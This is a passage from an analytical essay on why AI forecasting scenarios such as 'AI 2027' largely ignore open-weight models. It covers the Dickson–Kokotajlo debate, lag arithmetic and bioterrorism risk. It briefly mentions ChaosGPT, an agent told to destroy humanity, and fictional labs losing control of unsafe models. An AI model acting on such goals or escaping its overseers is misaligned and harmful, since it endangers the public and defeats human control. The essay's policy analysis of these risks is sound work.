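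- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open models are highly capable, but they lead the frontier after years of gradual progress.
- "Decentralised Mayhem" has about the right lag, but only after a single leap that ends a long slowdown.
- "Augmented Growth" has rapid progress and open models that have "partially narrowed" the gap, and AI is mostly safe. It appeared in June 2026, when the gap was already small, so it took little foresight.

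None of these scenarios shows what happened in 2025 and 2026, when closed models improved quickly month after month and open models kept following them. Laine's story came closer, with rapid progress and open models at most a year behind.

The scenarios' pairing of strong open models with slow progress has already affected how officials plan. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the updated scenarios to test its own policies. It assumed AI would be highly capable, so it chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. One of those was "Open Frontier", the only scenario in which open models are nearly as good as closed ones. The department therefore did not test its policies against a future in which any hospital or criminal could download a model almost as good as the best.

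## Why most authors left open models in the background

Few scenario writers have explained why open models play such a small part in their stories. Kokotajlo did so only in response to a complaint, when he commented on Andrew Dickson's 2025 LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*.

### Dickson's complaint and Kokotajlo's replies

Dickson wanted authors who leave open models out of their scenarios to explain what happened to those models, or how governments restricted them worldwide within a few years.

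He argued that open models are harder to restrain because nobody can monitor their users or take the weights back. He thought the problem was most urgent in biology. If superintelligence was only three years away, people would be able to download a good virology assistant well before then, and he asked how the world would avoid a supervirus in the meantime.

Open models also reach people more dangerous than the executives and officials in "AI 2027", who may be reckless but mostly want to avoid a war. North Korea, Iran and Russia might never train a leading model, but they have soldiers, hackers and computers, and could do a lot with a year-old model. Dickson also expected more experiments like ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity.

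Finally, he thought open models would matter more if the leading labs slowed down. A pause might make a lab less likely to lose control of its own AI, but it would also delay "the superintelligent AI policeman" that is supposed to protect everyone from other people's AI.

Kokotajlo replied that the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to make a supervirus by themselves, and that few groups would want to use them for that. He said he would worry a lot more if Dickson could show him, say, ten groups that would love to build a supervirus and lacked only the expertise. He also rejected Dickson's example of drone assassinations, because a killer can steer a drone by hand, and an AI-guided drone would use a tiny image-recognition model.

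He thought a minor lab might release an open equivalent of Agent-2 in 2028, unless the obvious risks deterred it. By then, he expected an "army of superintelligences" to be working in the economy and the military, and thought they would probably catch any terrorists who used the open model to build a weapon. Some terrorists might still make mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. But he thought the superintelligences would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe.

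Dickson's follow-up post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, says Kokotajlo wrote both replies. Two shorter comments are almost certainly his too, because the writer speaks for the team behind "AI 2027". In one, the writer argues that during an intelligence explosion a year is "so long that it means irrelevance". In the other, the writer explains that the team had very little space, and that in the race ending OpenBrain would realistically strike first at any rival that looked like a real threat, whether a terrorist group or another company. The writer adds that probably no rival would look like one, so this hadn't seemed worth describing.

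Kokotajlo said the team had thought about open models a bit but hadn't discussed them much, and that he wasn't confident in these answers. He encouraged Dickson to write an alternative scenario, even one of only three pages.

### What a three-month lag means in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's main argument is that a model so far behind would be irrelevant, and this follows from the numbers in his scenario. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's progress multiplier for each stage. Multiplying it by three months shows how much ordinary research separates OpenBrain from a developer three months behind.

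| Date in the story | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in three months, at the ordinary pace | Overall progress in three months, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | About 4 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 12 months | About 8 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 30 months | About 17 months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 75 months | 39 months |
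| September 2027 | 50 | 150 months | About 77 months |

The last column is lower because the multiplier covers only algorithms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress therefore speeds up by roughly the average of the multiplier and 1. (For a multiplier of 10 this gives 5.5, and they put it at about 5.)

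A three-month lag equals about four months of progress in early 2026 and more than six years of progress in September 2027. For algorithms alone, the September 2027 figure is twelve and a half years, which would reach back to March 2015, two years before Google researchers published the transformer.

The bottom row overstates the gap on that date, though, because it uses a multiplier of 50 for all three months, and OpenBrain has only just reached 50. An open model three months behind would match OpenBrain's best model from June, when the multiplier was 10. If the multiplier was about 16 in July and 25 in August, OpenBrain has since done 51 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research, or made about 27 months of progress overall, which is still an enormous lead.

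The lag might also grow. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. But DeepCent has a stolen copy of Agent-2 and 10% of the world's AI computing power. An open developer with fewer chips and no stolen model would probably fall further behind.

Other parts of the scenario suggest that open developers could catch up. AI 2027 warns that a high multiplier can't last, because research eventually runs into limits. If ordinary researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, a lab with a multiplier of 50 would reach them in 37 to 73 days. It would then have little left to discover, and a developer three months behind would have a chance to close the gap. In the scenario, OpenBrain avoids this by moving on to a new kind of AI, Agent-5.

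Good methods can also spread by word of mouth or through papers, sparing other developers the years of work behind them. In AI 2027, many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and a spy keeps passing them on until the summer of 2027. A commenter under Dickson's post noted that developers had copied reasoning models within months, sometimes for less than $5,000, and worried that one good paper might show everyone how to turn a mid-sized model into a weak AGI.

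Chips are harder to pass on than weights. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. A group with the weights and a thousandth of OpenBrain's computing power could run about 4,000 copies, but would have no hope of overtaking OpenBrain. Alexander similarly observes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading lab could.

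This argument depends on AI speeding up research as much as the scenario describes. Dickson asked for surveys or papers to support the claim that being a year behind would make open models irrelevant. Kokotajlo cited the research published with the scenario and said he wouldn't trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. He may be right about surveys, but without them the case for ignoring open models relies heavily on one team's forecast. That team also thought the progress it described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

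### Relative power and absolute danger

Dickson's best counterexample comes from the slowdown ending. In February 2028 OpenBrain's new model, Safer-3, can produce plans for a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson assumed that open models would be a year behind, which was Epoch AI's estimate at the time, so anyone could get such plans by February 2029. With a three-month lag, the date would be May 2028.

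Safer-3 speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of 200, so three months at that speed equals 50 years of ordinary research. The open model would be far out of date, but it would still plan as well as Safer-3 had in February. Dickson asked why an AI with 2027 abilities would be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028.

Dickson and Kokotajlo were arguing about different things. Kokotajlo's point about irrelevance concerns relative power, meaning who would win a race or a war, or could take over the world, and that depends on how far behind the open models are. Dickson is concerned with absolute danger, or what a small group could do with a model even if someone else had a much better one.

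The group with 4,000 copies of Agent-3 could not compete with OpenBrain, but hospitals and power companies would still have good reason to fear it. By the scenario's figures, it would have the equivalent of about 1,000 of the world's best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Similarly, better laboratories have not made the 1918 flu virus any less infectious. Medicine has also improved and would save many people, but only if it reached them in time.

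Kokotajlo and Dickson can therefore both be right, because an open model could help someone kill a great many people without affecting who controls the future. To dismiss that danger, Kokotajlo needs his separate claim that the leaders would use their advantage to protect everyone else in time.

### Would the defenders be ready?

On the scenario's dates, protection from superintelligence would come too late if open models lagged by three months. An open equivalent of Agent-3-mini, the July 2027 model that could help amateurs make a bioweapon, would appear in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain doesn't have superintelligence until December, two months later, and it would take longer still for anyone to use it to protect the public. With a one-year lag, the open equivalent would arrive in July 2028, when Agent-5 is already advising the government and working with the military. Kokotajlo's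 answer is much stronger with the longer lag, which is the one he had in mind.

The case for leaving open models in the background is also stronger if progress is fast. If events in 2027 took five times as long, which the authors considered plausible, the five months between Agent-3-mini and superintelligence would become 25. An open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would then arrive 22 months before superintelligence if open models lagged by three months, and 13 months before if they lagged by a year.

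In a follow-up post in February 2026, Dickson objected to the protection itself. He thought Kokotajlo's answer implied that by about 2028 the United States would be watching most users of open models worldwide and be ready to send in soldiers. He compared this to a mild version of philosopher Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone is under constant surveillance. Dickson doubted that any country could impose such a system on the others, or that it would be desirable, and complained that the scenario never mentions such a system. He added that AI models were already starting to help with bioweapons, while the army of superintelligences was "nowhere to be found".

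Dickson probably overstates how much surveillance would be needed. Terrorists have to buy equipment, recruit people and send messages, and intelligence agencies already catch some of them that way. A superintelligence with access to the same information should catch more. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves few traces, and if the weapon is a contagious virus, the defenders have to stop every group.

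Kokotajlo's answers are weakest for the slowdown ending. DeepCent is two months behind in September 2027 but catches up by December because OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to safer, less capable models. An open developer three months behind could have used the same pause, if it had enough chips. Open models play no part in this ending, although, as Dickson argued, it is where they ought to matter most.

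The argument that few groups want mass death doesn't depend on the speed of progress, and the historical record mostly supports it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody. However, some attackers failed because they lacked expertise. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but seriously hurt nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. A good adviser might have caught the mistake. Aum is one group from more than thirty years ago, and Kokotajlo asked for ten groups, but that is a demanding standard when a single group with the right virus could start a pandemic.

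Alexander worries more about criminals and terrorists using open models than about those models taking over, but he expects a warning. He thinks AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. A first small attack, or more likely a wave of hacking, would then frighten governments into banning open weights. He also puts closed models about six months ahead, which gives people some time to prepare. (He writes that this gap has held for several years, though in his 2025 post about "AI 2027" he had put it at a year or two.)

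He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that perhaps nobody would attempt an attack while it could still serve as a warning. In "AI 2027", progress is easily that fast. Alexander's reassurance is therefore most convincing if AI improves slowly, and Kokotajlo's if it improves quickly. At a speed in between, a serious attack might come without an earlier one as a warning and before the defenders arrive.

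Kokotajlo suggested that a minor lab might hold back a dangerous model, and the evidence so far is mixed. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed partly for security reasons, but several other developers published their strongest models in 2026. None of those models was as dangerous as the fictional ones, so developers have not yet faced the decision he described.

### Comparing other explanations with the texts

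Kokotajlo's reasons can't explain every omission. Neither the published entries of his 2021 story nor Ruby's story about 2023 to 2025 includes an intelligence explosion, so neither author could dismiss open models on those grounds. Dickson reports that when he asks researchers and other prominent thinkers why they leave open models out, by far the most common answer is that closed models will be too far ahead when it matters. That suggests Kokotajlo's view is widespread, but some of them may have thought of this argument only after a critic pointed out the omission.

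The table compares seven texts on features that might explain the omission. Apart from Kokotajlo's remark about space, the authors did not give these features as reasons, so the explanations below are inferences.

| Text | Main actors | Tabletop exercises | Author had worked at OpenAI | Role of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Many | None reported | No | None |
| "Situational Awareness" | A few labs, two governments | None reported | Yes | A short forecast |
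| Hobbhahn's story | Many | None reported | No | Three episodes about public or stolen models |
| Ruby's story | One company and its users | None reported | No | One sentence |
| Clymer's story | One company's model | None reported | No | Apparently none |
| Laine's story | Many | None reported | No | More than a dozen passages |
| "AI 2027" | Two companies, two governments | About 25 | One of five | One sentence |

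#### A small cast

Stories are easier to follow when they have few characters. *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander rewrote "in an engaging style", centers on two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent. Thousands of strangers who each modify a downloaded model would be hard to fit into such a story.

This explanation fits "AI 2027" and Clymer's and Laine's scenarios well, but not Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which follows companies, governments, churches and political movements and still has no open models.

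Lack of space is a weaker explanation. The scenario includes a long aside on how quickly a robot economy could double in size, with a comparison to algae spreading across the oceans, so there was room for a sentence about open models in each ending. It would also be surprising for the authors to leave out military strikes on rival companies if they had really expected them.

Some authors may also focus on a few labs because they expect a few labs to hold most of the power, and they would do so even with unlimited space. Kokotajlo has said in an interview that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

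A story's subject also affects how much it features open models. One commenter under Dickson's post distinguished stories about superintelligence taking over the world from stories about open-source AI taking over daily life. In the first kind, superintelligence arrives so soon that AI is still mostly a service from a few big companies, and open models stay in the background. Clymer's story and "AI 2027" are clearly of this kind, while Hobbhahn and Laine wrote much more about how people live and work.

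#### Exercises with a few seats

In a tabletop exercise, each player usually represents a decision-maker, such as a president or a chief executive. The many people who might download an open model are hard to represent this way. If the exercises behind "AI 2027" followed this pattern, open models would have come up mainly when someone playing another role thought to mention them.

This can't be the general explanation, because only one of the seven texts reports using such exercises. More than 100 people also gave feedback on "AI 2027", and their comments could have filled the gap. Perhaps few of them mentioned open models, which would fit Kokotajlo's admission that the team hadn't talked about the subject much. But the authors may have heard the objection and judged it minor.

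#### Experience at closed labs

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI, and *AI 2027* cites experience there as one basis for its forecast. People inside a closed lab see unreleased models and secret methods, which could make outsiders look less important to them. One online commenter argued that someone who leaves OpenAI over safety probably still shares most of its assumptions about which dangers are real.

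Having worked at OpenAI does not fully explain why most authors left open models in the background. Kokotajlo had already left them out in 2021, before he worked there. Aschenbrenner did discuss them, but only to explain why they would fall behind as labs kept their research secret. Clymer and Ruby had not worked at OpenAI, and they gave open models little or no space.

Some evidence outside these texts supports the idea. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of the next few years. According to Dickson, it never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. Many of the defences Amodei proposes, such as training a model to refuse and blocking dangerous answers, work only while the developer controls the model. The essay has no plot, so the need for a small cast does not explain the omission. On the other hand, Alexander reports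 that OpenAI, which also sells closed models, signed an open letter in support of open weights in 2026, though Anthropic did not.

#### A constant that nobody needed to mention

Authors who write year by year look for things that change. If open models are always about a year behind, little seems to happen to them, so they are easy to leave out. Alexander's remark that the gap had been stable for years and would probably stay that way fits this explanation. So does "AI 2027", which has only a single sentence about an open model catching up with Agent-0. Aschenbrenner is an exception, because he expected the gap to grow.

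Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, separated uncertain events from predetermined ones, such as the flood that is certain to follow within days of heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin. Planners who follow this approach put predetermined events in every scenario, because they will happen whichever scenario comes true. By the same logic, an author who was sure that open models would stay a year behind should have included them in every ending.

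#### Starting with a list

GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations both identified their main uncertainties before writing any scenarios. GO-Science's list included access to models, so it had to decide how open models were in each scenario. Someone who writes forward from the present has no such list as a reminder to consider openness.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was to blame. Some people got a version with several major causes missing. They should have attributed many more failures to "all other problems", but they raised that figure only a little, and experienced mechanics did not do much better. The comparison with AI scenarios is loose, but it may help explain why an important omission from a detailed scenario might not bother most of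 its readers.

The comparison between the two methods is imperfect. GO-Science was preparing for a summit while governments were arguing about whether to restrict open releases, so it would probably have considered openness anyway. Hobbhahn and Laine also gave open models a real role without reporting any such list.
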